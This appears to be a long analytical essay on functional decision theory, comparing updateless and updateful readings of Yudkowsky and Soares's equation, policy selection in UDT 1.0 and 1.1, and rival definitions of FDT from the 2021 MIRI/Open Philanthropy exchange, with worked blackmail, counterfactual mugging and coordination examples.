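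An agent using the updateful variant pays because, given that the letter has come, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000, however rare the blackmailer's mistakes are.

The other way of updating does not help her this time. Suppose she uses the letter to revise her beliefs about whether the blackmailer made a mistake, and then recomputes the rest. If she is confident that she refuses blackmail, the letter shows that he made one. She now holds the mistake fixed, which means the program is running regardless of what her function returns, so she should pay. If instead she had expected to pay, the letter would not suggest a mistake, and refusing would look slightly better. At an error rate of 0.09%, she prefers to refuse only if she had been at least 90% sure she would pay. Each expectation gives her a reason to act against it, so she cannot settle on refusing.

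Yudkowsky and Soares have Fiona, the FDT agent, refuse to pay while she holds the letter, "even though she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly". If she used that knowledge to revise her probabilities before comparing the options, she would give in. Her refusal is the clearest sign in the paper that FDT is updateless, since neither way of updating would lead her to the choice they endorse.

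The paper's other blackmail problem, called XOR blackmail, supports the same conclusion. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true has sent her a letter asking for $1,000. In it, he explains that he sends such a letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. Paying does not affect whether she has termites.

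Suppose the prior probability of termites is 10%. If N(letter) is "refuse", Fiona loses $1,000,000 in one case out of ten, or $100,000 on average. If it is "pay", her expected loss from termites is the same, but she also gets the letter and pays $1,000 in the nine cases out of ten without termites, which adds $900 to her average loss. Equation (4) therefore has her refuse. In the updateful variant, she sets her output first and then conditions on the letter. If the output is "pay", the letter implies that there are no termites, so she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", the letter implies that there are termites, so she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, as an EDT agent would. Yudkowsky and Soares use this problem to show that EDT rewards extortion, and they report that Fiona refuses, so they cannot have had this variant in mind.

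A companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), handles the problem in the same way. Its equation for FDT also has no term for conditioning on an observation, and what the agent has observed is one of the inputs to her algorithm. For XOR blackmail, Levinstein and Soares use the unconditional probability of termites and include the cases in which no letter arrives. (They charge her the $1,000 even in those cases, which makes paying look $100 worse than it is in the example above but doesn't change the verdict.) In a note, they say that the version of FDT they favour has a few further differences, and refer readers elsewhere for details.

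### How far the wording settles the matter

Much of the wording around the examples also supports an updateless reading. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution". They raise the worry that she is ignoring information, and reply that she uses it to choose the node on which she intervenes. They want agents to consider that they might have seen something different had they acted differently. They also accept that this can mean "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". Schwarz, who thought the paper's advice insane, understood it the same way. On his account, an FDT agent can see the million in the box, but this is irrelevant to her choice under the theory.

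Three passages suggest otherwise. One is the general formula for expected utility, equation (1), which concerns what would happen if the agent acted after observing x. Taken literally, this does not fit Fiona, because when she considers two-boxing on a full box, she imagines a scenario in which she probably sees an empty one. But equation (1) is only a template, and each theory interprets its hooked arrow differently. Equation (4) does include x, in the name N(x). The mismatch shows that the template fits FDT loosely, not that FDT agents should condition on x.

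A more awkward passage describes the agent's model of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it could be "a full Bayesian probability distribution updated on her observations thus far". An agent who put such a distribution into equation (4) would have updated before she started calculating. The phrase comes from a loose list of what a world-model might be, meant to cover agents of all three kinds, which also includes a collection of intuitions and the contents of a neural network. They then explain that the theories differ over how to represent the model. For EDT they specify a distribution conditioned on x, and for FDT they ask for a distribution and a graph. They neither repeat nor withdraw the remark about updating when they describe FDT's model.

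The third passage is a displayed formula in the discussion of the transparent Newcomb problem. It has Fiona look for the action a that maximises

E(V | do(N(full) = a, OBS = full)

with one closing bracket missing. If the bracket belongs after the first a, then OBS = full is a condition and the formula is the updateful variant, which would have her take both boxes. The calculation printed directly below it gives her nearly a million for one-boxing and about $11,000 for two-boxing, so it does not use that condition. If the bracket belongs at the end, Fiona is setting her own observation by intervention, which the paper nowhere explains. Most likely the term is left over from the formulas for CDT and EDT just above, where it does belong. Two further slips in the same pair of examples, the misprinted $10,010 and the wrong error rate, make this easier to believe. The worked numbers deserve more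 weight than the formula, because a reader can check them and they agree with equation (4).

### Which distribution is P?

Equation (4) is updateless with respect to x, since x never changes the probabilities the agent uses. But those probabilities come from P, and the equation doesn't require P to be a prior. If an agent has conditioned on some earlier observation and uses the result as P, every comparison she makes will use those updated probabilities.

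In counterfactual mugging, equation (4) can tell the agent to pay or to refuse, depending on whether P already includes the news that the coin landed tails. The dilemma is not among the nine in the paper, so we have to apply the equation ourselves. Let N(asked) be the output of FDT when Omega has announced that the coin landed tails and has asked for $100. Arrows lead from N(asked) to Omega's prediction and to what the agent does after tails, but not to the coin, so intervening on N(asked) doesn't change the coin's probabilities. If P gives heads a probability of one half, paying wins the prize after heads and costs $100 after tails, so the agent pays, as a UDT agent does. If P already includes the news of tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing, so she refuses, as a TDT agent does.

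The paper's own dilemmas don't show this. Observations matter in four of them: Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent Newcomb problem and the two blackmail problems. In each, what the agent observes depends at least partly on her own decision function. She never learns something like the result of a coin toss, which she could not have affected but which determines whether her answer costs her money or earns it.

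Several details suggest that P is meant to be a prior. The equations for CDT and EDT condition P on OBS = x, which would be pointless if P already took x into account, and equation (4) uses the same letter. When Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent's history growing from x to a longer history y, P and G stay the same. They also call P an "initial belief state" in a remark about EDT. If x is everything the agent has ever observed and P never changes, P must predate all of those observations.

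In the worked examples, however, P already includes things the agent must have learned by observation. When Fiona faces the transparent boxes, her P contains the rules of the game, the sums of money and the predictor's 99% record. The authors describe their distributions as models of the situation an agent is facing, so the description of the problem belongs in P and only the sight of the full box is left for x. Her P is a prior relative to that one observation. If we follow the same practice in the mugging, the rules of Omega's game go into P, the report of tails goes into x, and she pays. This is the most natural way to extend the paper, but the definition doesn't require it. In Nesov's version, the agent learns the rules and the result of the toss in the same conversation, and equation (4) gives no reason to put one in P and the other in x.

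Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a related complaint about the companion paper by Levinstein and Soares, who assume that the agent has a credence function P without explaining how it relates to objective reality. They also don't specify when the agent formed P. The timing can change what FDT recommends, but in ordinary cases it doesn't matter for CDT or EDT, because those agents will condition on everything they have seen, and the result is the same whether they do so all at once or gradually.

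Suppose Omega tells Fiona on Tuesday evening that the coin landed tails, and wants her answer on Wednesday morning. If she counts everything she has ever seen as part of x, she pays. But suppose she conditions P on the day's observations each night and starts a fresh x each morning. She would have paid the $100 on Tuesday evening, but by Wednesday morning P has been conditioned on the report of tails, so she refuses. Omega is predicting her Wednesday answer, so she would have received nothing if the coin had landed heads. She applied equation (4) correctly on both days. Ruling this out would require a further condition on P, such as that it never be conditioned on the agent's observations, and the 2017 paper does not state one.

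## Choosing an action and choosing a policy

If Yudkowsky and Soares had added such a condition, P would always be a prior, but Fiona would still choose only the output for what she has just observed. She would have to guess what her function returns for other observations. She could instead use policy selection, where each option is a complete policy with an output for every observation, and then look up the output she needs. She would be updateless either way, because that depends on which probabilities she uses to value her options, not on what the options are.

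Writers often conflate policy selection with updatelessness. The LessWrong forum's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* includes both in its definition, which says that the optimal agent has the best policy as judged by its prior beliefs. The abstract of Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) lists policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two recent insights, but does not list updatelessness separately. In a later online discussion of the FDT paper, Soares said that he and others used to attribute to policy selection a lot of what actually results from not updating. His example was blackmail, where an FDT agent refuses to pay because of the effect refusing has in the world where no letter came.

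The mechanical blackmail problem supports his claim. Fiona refuses after comparing two outputs of N(letter), and the comparison doesn't include what she would do without a letter. An agent using Dai's first formula for UDT also pays in counterfactual mugging, even though it chooses an output for only one input. So a theory can be updateless without selecting policies, and equation (4) is an example. To see what policy selection adds, we need a problem in which the best output for one observation depends on the output for another.

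### The coloured rooms

Two people who use the same decision function wake up in separate rooms, one red and one blue. Each knows the colour of her own room and must press button A or button B without communicating with the other. Each receives $100 if they press different buttons and nothing if they press the same one. They win if their shared function returns A in the red room and B in the blue room, or the other way round.

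Under equation (4), the agent in the red room intervenes on N(red). No arrow leads from N(red) to N(blue), so she needs a probability q that N(blue) is A. Her options are then worth:

Press A: (1 − q) × $100

Press B: q × $100

She presses B if she thinks A is the more likely choice in the blue room, and A if she thinks B is. The agent in the blue room makes the same calculation with her probability that N(red) is A. If P treats the two colours alike, these probabilities are equal, so both agents press the same button and get nothing. If both probabilities are exactly one half, each agent is indifferent, and a shared tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, also makes them press the same button. Updating on the colour of the room doesn't change this, because the prize depends only on whether the two outputs differ.

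Dai found this flaw in his own first formula, now known as UDT 1.0, using a similar puzzle about two numbered copies of an agent. UDT 1.0 has no graph to separate the two outputs, so the agent in the red room has to ask what her pressing A would imply about what the agent in the blue room presses. If it implies that the other agent also presses A, then by symmetry B implies B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that the other agent presses B, then by symmetry B implies A, so both options appear to be worth $100 and she may as well press A. But the agent in the blue room reasons the same way and also presses A.

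UDT 1.0 agents could still win if they were built with a mathematical intuition subroutine that already predicts A in the red room and B in the blue one, because each agent would then do what the subroutine predicts. Equation (4) gives the same result if P contains that prediction. But then whoever supplied the prediction has solved the problem for the agents.

### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, slightly condensed, the two versions are:

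UDT 1.0: Y* = argmax over Y of Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E); return Y*

UDT 1.1: f* = argmax over f of Σ M(f, E) · U(E); return f*(X)

X, Y and U are as in Dai's first formula, E is a combination of histories, and f is a possible mapping from all inputs to outputs. M, the mathematical intuition, gives E probability M(X, Y, E) if the algorithm returns Y on input X, and probability M(f, E) if the algorithm implements f.

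Neither version conditions on X, so both are updateless. In UDT 1.1, the agent finds f* without using X, then uses X only to look up her answer. McAllister points out that the agent can therefore find f* before receiving any input, and doesn't need to repeat the calculation as long as she remembers the result.

In the coloured rooms, there are four mappings to compare. The two that assign the same button to both rooms are worth nothing, and the other two are worth $100 to each agent. The agents still need to break a tie, but now it is between mappings. If both use alphabetical order, the rule that made them fail under UDT 1.0, both choose "A in red, B in blue". Each then presses the button listed for her room, and they succeed.

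Yudkowsky and Soares knew of this improvement and preferred it. They say so in two footnotes, numbered 7 and 16. Footnote 7 has agents compare policies instead of actions in the authors' preferred version of FDT. Footnote 16 explains that the agent intervenes on the node for her function as a whole, obtains a policy, and applies her inputs to it to get an action. They do not print an equation for this version, but from their description it would be:

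Policy FDT: π* = argmax over π of E(V | do(N = π)); perform π*(x)

N without an argument stands for the entire function, and π stands for a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares left this version out of the main text for simplicity, and said it would make no difference to the dilemmas they discuss. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, Fiona already follows the best policy when she chooses each output separately.

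### Does it take more than one agent?

The footnotes also contain a broader claim, that the choice between actions and policies matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Footnote 16 qualifies this with "so far as we can tell". The coloured rooms dilemma fits the claim because it involves two people, but we can change the story without changing the arithmetic.

In one variant, a person wakes up on two consecutive days, once in a red room and once in a blue room, and on neither day remembers what she did on the other. She gets $100 if she presses different buttons on the two days. One might still count her as two agents, one for each day. In another variant, she wakes only once, in a red or a blue room, and a predictor works out which button she would have pressed if the room had been the other colour. She gets $100 if the predicted button differs from the one she presses. Here one person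 makes one choice, but she still has to coordinate it with the choice she would have made in a situation that never arises.

LessWrong's entry on UDT has a similar example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and asks whether she would like $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and gives her nothing if the two answers differ. Let h be her probability that she would have asked for $10 on the other side of the coin. Asking for $10 is then worth $10 × h, and asking for $20 is worth $20 × (1 − h). If h is above two thirds whichever way the coin lands, she asks for $10 on both sides, so her expectation comes true and she gets $10 when she could have had $20. A UDT 1.1 agent compares asking for $10 on both sides with asking for $20 on both, and chooses $20.

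A commenter put a further case of this kind to Soares. The agent is about to learn the value of some mathematical quantity O, which she thinks is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and will then choose action 0 or action 1. A predictor knows her source code but does not know O, so he predicts what she would do in each case. Let p₀ be the predicted probability of action 1 if O is 0, and p₁ the predicted probability of action 1 if O is 1. Her utility depends on nothing but these two predictions:

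U = p₀ − 100 × (p₀ − p₁)²

The formula gives a small reward for choosing action 1 when O is 0 and a very large penalty for behaving differently in the two cases. If she cannot randomise and the predictor never errs, each prediction is either 0 or 1 and there are only four possibilities:

| | Action 0 if O is 1 | Action 1 if O is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 if O is 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Action 1 if O is 0 | −99 | 1 |

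Suppose she learns that O is 0 and is confident that she would have chosen action 0 if O had been 1. By equation (4), action 0 is worth about 0 and action 1 about −99, so she chooses action 0. If she instead learns that O is 1 and is confident that she would have chosen action 0 if O had been 0, action 0 is worth about 0 and action 1 about −100, so she chooses action 0 again. She therefore ends up with 0, although choosing action 1 in both cases would have given her 1. She would choose action 1 on learning that O is 0 only if she thought it at least 49.5% likely that she would also have chosen it if O had been 1. Policy FDT compares all four cells and picks the one worth 1.

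(The restriction to definite choices matters here. If she could choose action 1 with probability 0.005 when O is 0, and never when O is 1, her utility would be 0.0025, slightly better than 0. So an agent who can randomise has some reason to move away from always choosing action 0.)

Soares replied that he had not thought of framing such problems in terms of a predictor, and he agreed that it was incorrect to say the difference matters only in multi-agent dilemmas. He then proposed a weaker claim, that policy selection matters only in problems that one can transform into multi-agent ones. He counted a problem as multi-agent if winning requires the agents to coordinate "logically-before" they make their observations, that is, to settle their answers jointly through reasoning that does not depend on what any of them sees. His test was to ask whether all the instances of him in a problem need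 to get together beforehand, or whether each can manage alone once it has made its observation. By this test, each can manage alone in the transparent Newcomb problem.

The weaker claim holds in the examples above, but partly because of how Soares defined his terms. If "multi-agent" means that the agent's answers to different observations need joint planning, it is close to a truism that joint planning matters only in multi-agent problems. The arithmetic suggests a more informative criterion for an agent that evaluates everything from one prior, with one utility function. Policy selection matters when there are several policies that no change to a single entry would improve, because equation (4) alone does not determine which of them the agent should expect to follow. The best policy is always one of these, so an agent who used equation (4) and expected to follow it would have no reason to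 depart from it. But others can be far from the best, like asking for $10 on both sides of the coin.

### The guard and the inmate

A post from 2025, *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, uses a different kind of example to argue that equation (4) falls short of UDT. Someone clones a deterministic agent and has the two clones play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. A random draw makes one of them the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her own role, and they cannot communicate. The guard always gets one unit more than an inmate would in the same position, which leaves the incentives of the ordinary dilemma intact:

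| Guard | Inmate | Guard's payoff | Inmate's payoff | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the ordinary dilemma with a twin, both players have the same inputs, so a single node controls both choices and FDT agents cooperate. Here the inputs differ. The guard intervenes on N(guard) and the inmate on N(inmate), and neither node is downstream of the other, since a function can return one thing for guards and another for inmates. The guard therefore treats the inmate's choice as independent of her own. Defecting gains her 2 or 4 units, depending on what the inmate does, so she defects. The same is true for the inmate, so she defects too. They end up with 0 and −1, when they could have had 4 and 3.

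The author considers whether the two outputs could be linked because N(guard) and N(inmate) both depend on some further computation C. But equation (4) has the agent intervene on N(guard), which cuts the arrow from C, so the link would help only if she intervened on C itself. The author concludes that an agent who knew she was going to play this game would choose to become a UDT agent instead of an FDT agent. FDT would then fail a test that Yudkowsky and Soares had used against CDT, which is that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use.

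A commenter, Menotim, quoted footnote 7 in reply. He argued that the problem disappears if FDT returns a policy, so it is a defect of the simpler versions of both FDT and UDT, and the same change fixes both. The author accepted this. One would add a policy node upstream of all the individual decisions, intervene on that node, and calculate an updateless expected value for every combination of decisions. The author was disappointed that the body of the paper did not use this version, and added a correction at the top of the post saying that the result applies to the paper's formulation but not necessarily to the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

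The correction is right about what the footnote says, but the difference in this game comes from evaluating options from before the draw, not from selecting a policy. The author assumes for the sake of argument that FDT is updateless, yet has the guard count only the guard's payoffs. An agent who evaluates her options from before the draw is as likely to be the inmate as the guard. If she turns out to be the inmate, N(guard) determines what her twin does to her. Setting N(guard) to "cooperate" therefore lowers her payoff as guard but raises her payoff as inmate by more. As the last column of the table shows, it raises her average payoff from 0.5 to 3.5 if inmates cooperate, and from −0.5 to 0.5 if they defect. The same holds for N(inmate). So under equation (4), cooperation is the best output for each role, even when the two outputs are chosen one at a time, provided that P does not yet include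 the result of the draw.

If P does include it, choosing a whole policy does not help. A guard who counts only her own payoff will prefer the policy on which guards defect and inmates cooperate, which gives her 6. An inmate will prefer the reverse, which gives her 5. Each performs her part of the policy she prefers, so both defect. The post's opening summary, that FDT fails because it updates and UDT does not, is closer to correct than the argument about separate nodes.

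### Choosing a policy after updating

The guard who picks her favourite policy is an example of policy selection without updatelessness. The combination is coherent. In the present notation, it would be:

Updateful policy FDT: π* = argmax over π of E(V | do(N = π), OBS = x); perform π*(x)

An agent who follows this rule wins in the coloured rooms. She knows that her room is red, but someone else is in the blue room, or a predictor is considering what she would do there, so the blue entry in her policy still affects whether she gets the $100. Both agents rank the four policies the same way whichever colour they see, so they choose the same one. In counterfactual mugging, however, she refuses to pay, for the same reason a TDT agent does.

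Her position is still odd, because she chooses a complete policy but carries out only one entry of it, and leaves the others to instances of her function that may have seen something different. If their observations lead them to rank the policies differently, they will choose other policies, and the instances together will not act as her policy specifies. This happens to the guard and the inmate, who between them follow "defect in both roles", a policy that each considers worse than "cooperate in both roles". An agent who uses a prior to select policies avoids this, as long as all her instances use the same prior and the same utility function.

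Policy selection and updatelessness thus solve different problems. In this table, "from the prior" means before the agent learns how the coin landed, which room she is in, or which role she has:

| What the agent chooses | Counterfactual mugging | Coloured rooms | Guard and inmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, after updating | Refuses | Can fail | Both defect |
| One output, from the prior | Pays | Can fail | Both cooperate |
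| Whole policy, after updating | Refuses | Wins | Both defect |
| Whole policy, from the prior | Pays | Wins | Both cooperate |

The coloured rooms and the predictor's two questions are therefore objections to equation (4) as Yudkowsky and Soares printed it, and the version in their footnotes avoids both. Under either version, the guard and the inmate defect if P already includes their roles and cooperate if it does not.

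## Rival definitions of functional decision theory

Two of the four theories in that table have the agent update before she chooses. Both still have her choose what her decision function returns, so whether they are versions of FDT depends on how one defines FDT. The fullest record of the disagreement is the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which Bensinger posted in August 2021. It began when Joe Carlsmith, one of the two philosophers from Open Philanthropy, asked for a case in which FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. Demski replied that Carlsmith was comparing a framework with a specific theory. By the end, the participants had described FDT in four ways.

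### Four accounts in one conversation

Demski's account is the broadest. He called FDT an "overarching framework" for decision theories in the MIRI style, and said that its updateful form is "basically TDT". TDT and UDT would then both be kinds of FDT. He later said that such theories share the idea that an agent controls "the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you". Almost everyone who has thought hard about the subject accepts this, he said, but people can reasonably disagree about updating and about the right kind of "if". He suggested that the theories also share the wish to pay in counterfactual mugging. Someone who thinks updatelessness is doomed could still want to pay and look for another way to justify it. TDT has only the first feature, since its agents take account of everyone who computes the same function but refuse to pay. Demski can therefore count TDT as FDT only if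 the wish to pay is optional.

Bensinger agreed that FDT was an umbrella term but denied that it was "so overarching as to include TDT". He thought it originally meant something like "UDT-ish approaches", and later in the conversation described the intended meaning more exactly as "yes algorithm, yes updateless, agnostic about counterfactuals-vs-conditionals". On this account, an FDT agent chooses the output of her function and evaluates it from a prior, but she may suppose an output by either intervening or conditioning on it.

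Carlsmith had been "rounding FDT off" to updateless CDT. He remembered the 2017 paper as recommending payment in counterfactual mugging and using the do operator on causal graphs, so he thought it answered both questions Demski left open, but he warned that he was going by impressions from skimming. The paper does not include counterfactual mugging, though an agent following equation (4) would pay if P is a prior.

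Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, saw the paper as an attempt to persuade decision theorists to think of themselves as algorithms instead of physical objects. In his view, "the heart of FDT is about the algorithm question", and the paper may or may not settle other questions. This leaves open which theories the name excludes, so one could combine his account with either Demski's or Bensinger's.

Outside the conversation, Levinstein and Soares call FDT a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. This wording implies that FDT includes UDT as a special case but replaces TDT. They do not explain in what respect FDT is more general than UDT. FDT might be neutral only about the kind of "if", as Bensinger holds, or about updating as well.

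The Alignment Forum's undated and unsigned encyclopedia entry on TDT describes the FDT paper as "agnostic" between updateless and updateful approaches. It also presents FDT as TDT's successor because FDT "backs off" from updating. These statements are consistent only if backing off means that FDT no longer requires updating but still permits it, in which case FDT would permit something the entry describes as a fundamental mistake.

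A LessWrong commenter goes further, in what they describe as a third-hand account. They write that the name FDT was supposed to cover both TDT and UDT, but that the paper relied so heavily on TDT's diagrams and interventions that FDT became little more than a new name for TDT, and too narrow to include UDT. This contradicts Levinstein and Soares, who treat UDT as a special case of FDT. The commenter also lists paying in counterfactual mugging as one of the marks of a MIRI-style theory, but acknowledges that a TDT agent pays only if it also reasons anthropically.

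| Account | Must FDT be updateless? | Must it use interventions? | Is TDT a form of FDT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski, 2021 | No | No | Yes |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Yes | No | No |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Garrabrant, 2021 | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Levinstein and Soares, 2020 | Not stated | Their equation does | No, FDT succeeds it |
| Alignment Forum, undated | No | Yes, or something close | By implication |

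### Garrabrant's grid

Garrabrant proposed to replace the one disputed name with three separate choices, which give a grid of eight possible theories. Carlsmith restated them as questions about an agent who is evaluating something, X:

- Is X an act by a physical object, or something about the agent's algorithm?
- Does she evaluate X by intervening, as in CDT, or by conditioning, as in EDT?
- Does she use everything she knows, or only a prior?

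The theories discussed so far fit into the grid like this:

| | Updateful | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| Physical object, intervening | CDT | Updateless CDT |
| Physical object, conditioning | EDT | Updateless EDT about a physical agent |
| Algorithm, intervening | TDT | Equation (4) |
| Algorithm, conditioning | An evidential version of TDT | UDT, roughly |

TDT belongs in the third row because Yudkowsky presents it as an extension of causal decision networks that represents the decision-maker as a computation. UDT belongs in the lower half because Dai, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm. Its row is harder to determine because his first formula leaves the meaning of "if" to an unspecified subroutine. The fourth row is the better guess, since LessWrong's entry on UDT describes his formulation as closer to EDT than to CDT.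 Equation (4) belongs in the right-hand column if P is a prior, and otherwise in the left-hand column, next to TDT.

The grid also shows that Carlsmith's phrase "updateless CDT" is ambiguous. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging thinks of herself as a physical object, evaluates her options from the prior, and intervenes on her act of paying. Her act does not affect Omega's prediction, so paying costs her $100 half the time and gains her nothing. Its expected value is −$50, so she refuses, although she has not updated on anything.

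Carlsmith probably had a different agent in mind, since he spoke of reasoning about "what sort of policy to have". If this agent intervenes on a physical disposition that Omega examines before making his prediction, she pays, because the disposition to pay is worth $4,950. But if her twin in the prisoner's dilemma is in another room, causally unconnected to her disposition, changing her disposition does not change his. She therefore defects, whereas an agent following equation (4) cooperates. So updateless CDT is the same as FDT only if the agent also identifies with her algorithm. Carlsmith was unsure whether that would make a difference.

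Demski thought that the choice between algorithm and physical object combined two separate ideas. An agent cannot change her whole algorithm, he argued, but she does control her policy, which is roughly the mapping from inputs to outputs that the algorithm carries out. He would therefore give her three options:

- She is one physical instance, and evaluates actions for that instance alone.
- She is all her instances, and evaluates an action for all of them at once.
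- She is her policy, and evaluates whole policies.

This makes twelve possible theories. The decision covers a single instance in CDT and EDT, all instances that receive the same input in Equation (4) and UDT 1.0, and the policy in UDT 1.1 and the version of FDT in the paper's footnotes. Demski credits TDT with the idea of controlling one's policy, but Yudkowsky's 2009 formula varies a single output, so TDT fits at least as well with the theories that cover all instances receiving the same input.

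Demski said that someone who accepts the middle option might get Newcomb's problem right but be confused by the transparent version, where the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. He thought this was once common on LessWrong. Equation (4) avoids the confusion without evaluating policies, because the agent intervenes on N(full).

The choice about algorithms is also a matter of degree. Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives an example in its *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* of a candidate who loses an election by 50,220 votes to 50,833. One more vote would have changed nothing. But if 614 of his supporters stayed at home for the same reasons, they could have elected him had each thought of herself as deciding for all of them.

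Nick Beckstead, the other philosopher from Open Philanthropy, asked how anyone could estimate the size of such a group. Demski replied that he would ask how strongly other people's decisions correlate with his own, and how much that correlation grows if he sets aside some of what he knows. He thought the group would usually be small for voting, since few voters decide by thinking about decision theory. His method uses conditioning and partial updatelessness to work out which agents count as instances of oneself, so the three choices are harder to separate in an actual decision than in a table.

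### Sorting the paper's successes

LessWrong's entry on FDT says the theory beats CDT in Newcomb's problem, EDT in the smoking lesion problem, and both in Parfit's hitchhiker. In the smoking lesion problem, which has the same structure as Yudkowsky's chewing-gum example, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The grid shows that FDT succeeds in these three problems for different reasons.

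Death in Damascus, another of the paper's problems, belongs with Newcomb's problem. In the version that Levinstein and Soares use, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She values her life at $1,000, and she can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where she will be and chosen that city, and his predictions are never wrong.

If a CDT agent is 90% sure that she will stay, she thinks Death is probably in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But once she leans towards fleeing, she has reason to think that Death is in Aleppo, and staying looks better. She is indifferent only when her probability of staying is 0.5005. On one account of CDT she may then do either, so she sometimes pays $1 to die in Aleppo. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever her decision function sends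 her. She dies either way, so she stays and saves the dollar, as does an EDT agent.

In the next table, "yes" means that the theory recommends the same choice as Yudkowsky and Soares. "Recomputing" refers to the version of TDT in which the agent supposes a different output and then recomputes what she has observed.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | Equation (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, twin prisoner's dilemma, Death in Damascus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
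| Smoking lesion | Yes | No, but disputed | Yes | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Yes | No | If recomputing | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent Newcomb | No | No | If recomputing | Yes |
| Mechanical blackmail | No | No | No | Yes |

CDT and TDT differ only in whether the agent chooses an act or the output of an algorithm. That change is enough for the three problems in the top row and, with recomputing, for the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes. Garrabrant's emphasis on the algorithm therefore fits most of the paper's case against CDT.

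TDT and equation (4) differ in whether the agent updates. Mechanical blackmail is the only problem in the table where every version of TDT fails, because a TDT agent who holds the letter cannot settle on refusing. If the paper had omitted this problem, one could read its results as those of a carefully stated TDT.

By contrast, EDT already gives the recommended answer in the top row, so an EDT agent does not need to identify with her algorithm there. If she stops updating, she also gives the recommended answer in the bottom two rows and in XOR blackmail. For example, under the prior, a policy of refusing mechanical blackmail is correlated with receiving very few letters. The smoking lesion is therefore the only problem in the table that might require interventions instead of conditioning.

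Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion as a case that might separate FDT from updateless EDT, but Demski replied that EDT and CDT do the same thing in it. One common argument for Demski's claim is that an agent who already knows how strongly she wants to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from deciding to smoke. If the argument is right, none of the paper's successes depends on interventions once the agent is updateless. That would support Bensinger's view that FDT can be neutral about the kind of "if" it uses, although the equation printed in the paper is not neutral.

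### Are these theories comparable?

In September 2022, a writer on LessWrong used the same grid to argue that the paper should not have compared FDT directly with CDT and EDT. The writer held that whether an agent is an algorithm or a physical object is a question outside decision theory, which we should settle before comparing theories about the same kind of agent. On this view, FDT cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma because it treats the twins as one agent, while CDT treats them as two, so the theories address different problems. The writer compared this to two utilitarians who disagree only about which beings are conscious. They will recommend different acts, but we can't learn anything about ethics from the difference.

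The post supports this with an invented rival called genetic decision theory, which identifies an agent with her genes. Identical twins are then a single agent, so the theory tells them to cooperate, and they do better than twins who follow CDT. Nobody would take this as a reason to identify people with their genes. The writer concludes that the money agents win cannot justify identifying them with their algorithms either.

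Commenters replied that the genetic theory is false, because twins who grow up together know that they sometimes decide differently, and a follower of the theory would cooperate with a twin who defects. The writer agreed, and said that a view of what agents are should be criticised by its predictions, as the commenters had done, instead of by how much its followers win.

Accurate predictions rule out the genetic theory, but they cannot be used to choose between CDT and FDT. A CDT agent can predict her exact twin's choice as well as an FDT agent can, and she can accept that Omega has a copy of her in his head. The only difference is that she does not think she decides what the copy chooses. The post is right that comparing winnings does not settle the dispute either, since each side has its own way of assigning winnings to an act.

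The post's argument implies that updatelessness is what makes FDT a distinct theory, whereas Garrabrant used the same grid to argue that updatelessness is secondary. If we follow the post's advice and treat every agent as an algorithm, CDT becomes TDT, and FDT differs from it only in being updateless. If we treat every agent as a physical object, then according to the post, what we call FDT is just updateless CDT, so updatelessness is again the only difference from CDT. Anyone who counts TDT as FDT has to reject the post's advice or accept that some forms of FDT are just CDT applied to algorithms.

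The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes a similar complaint, that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". It also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of academics' lack of interest in these theories comes from a disagreement about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean.

### The authors' intention

Bensinger's account fits the authors' intention best, but much of the evidence for this is second-hand. He had already explained the name "FDT" in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong thread that Chris Leong started in July 2018 by asking how FDT differed from TDT and UDT. Bensinger thought the authors avoided "UDT" partly because it seemed less likely to catch on, and partly because people had used it for many different things. He called FDT the "superset/family of UDT-ish views".

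He passed on a comment from Soares, who said he had tried to make the paper's formalization general enough to allow an approach based on conditioning, although the paper's emphasis was elsewhere. So at least one author meant to be neutral about which kind of "if" the theory uses. Soares didn't mention trying to be neutral about updating. His explanation in the same thread of why FDT agents refuse blackmail would make no sense for an agent who had updated.

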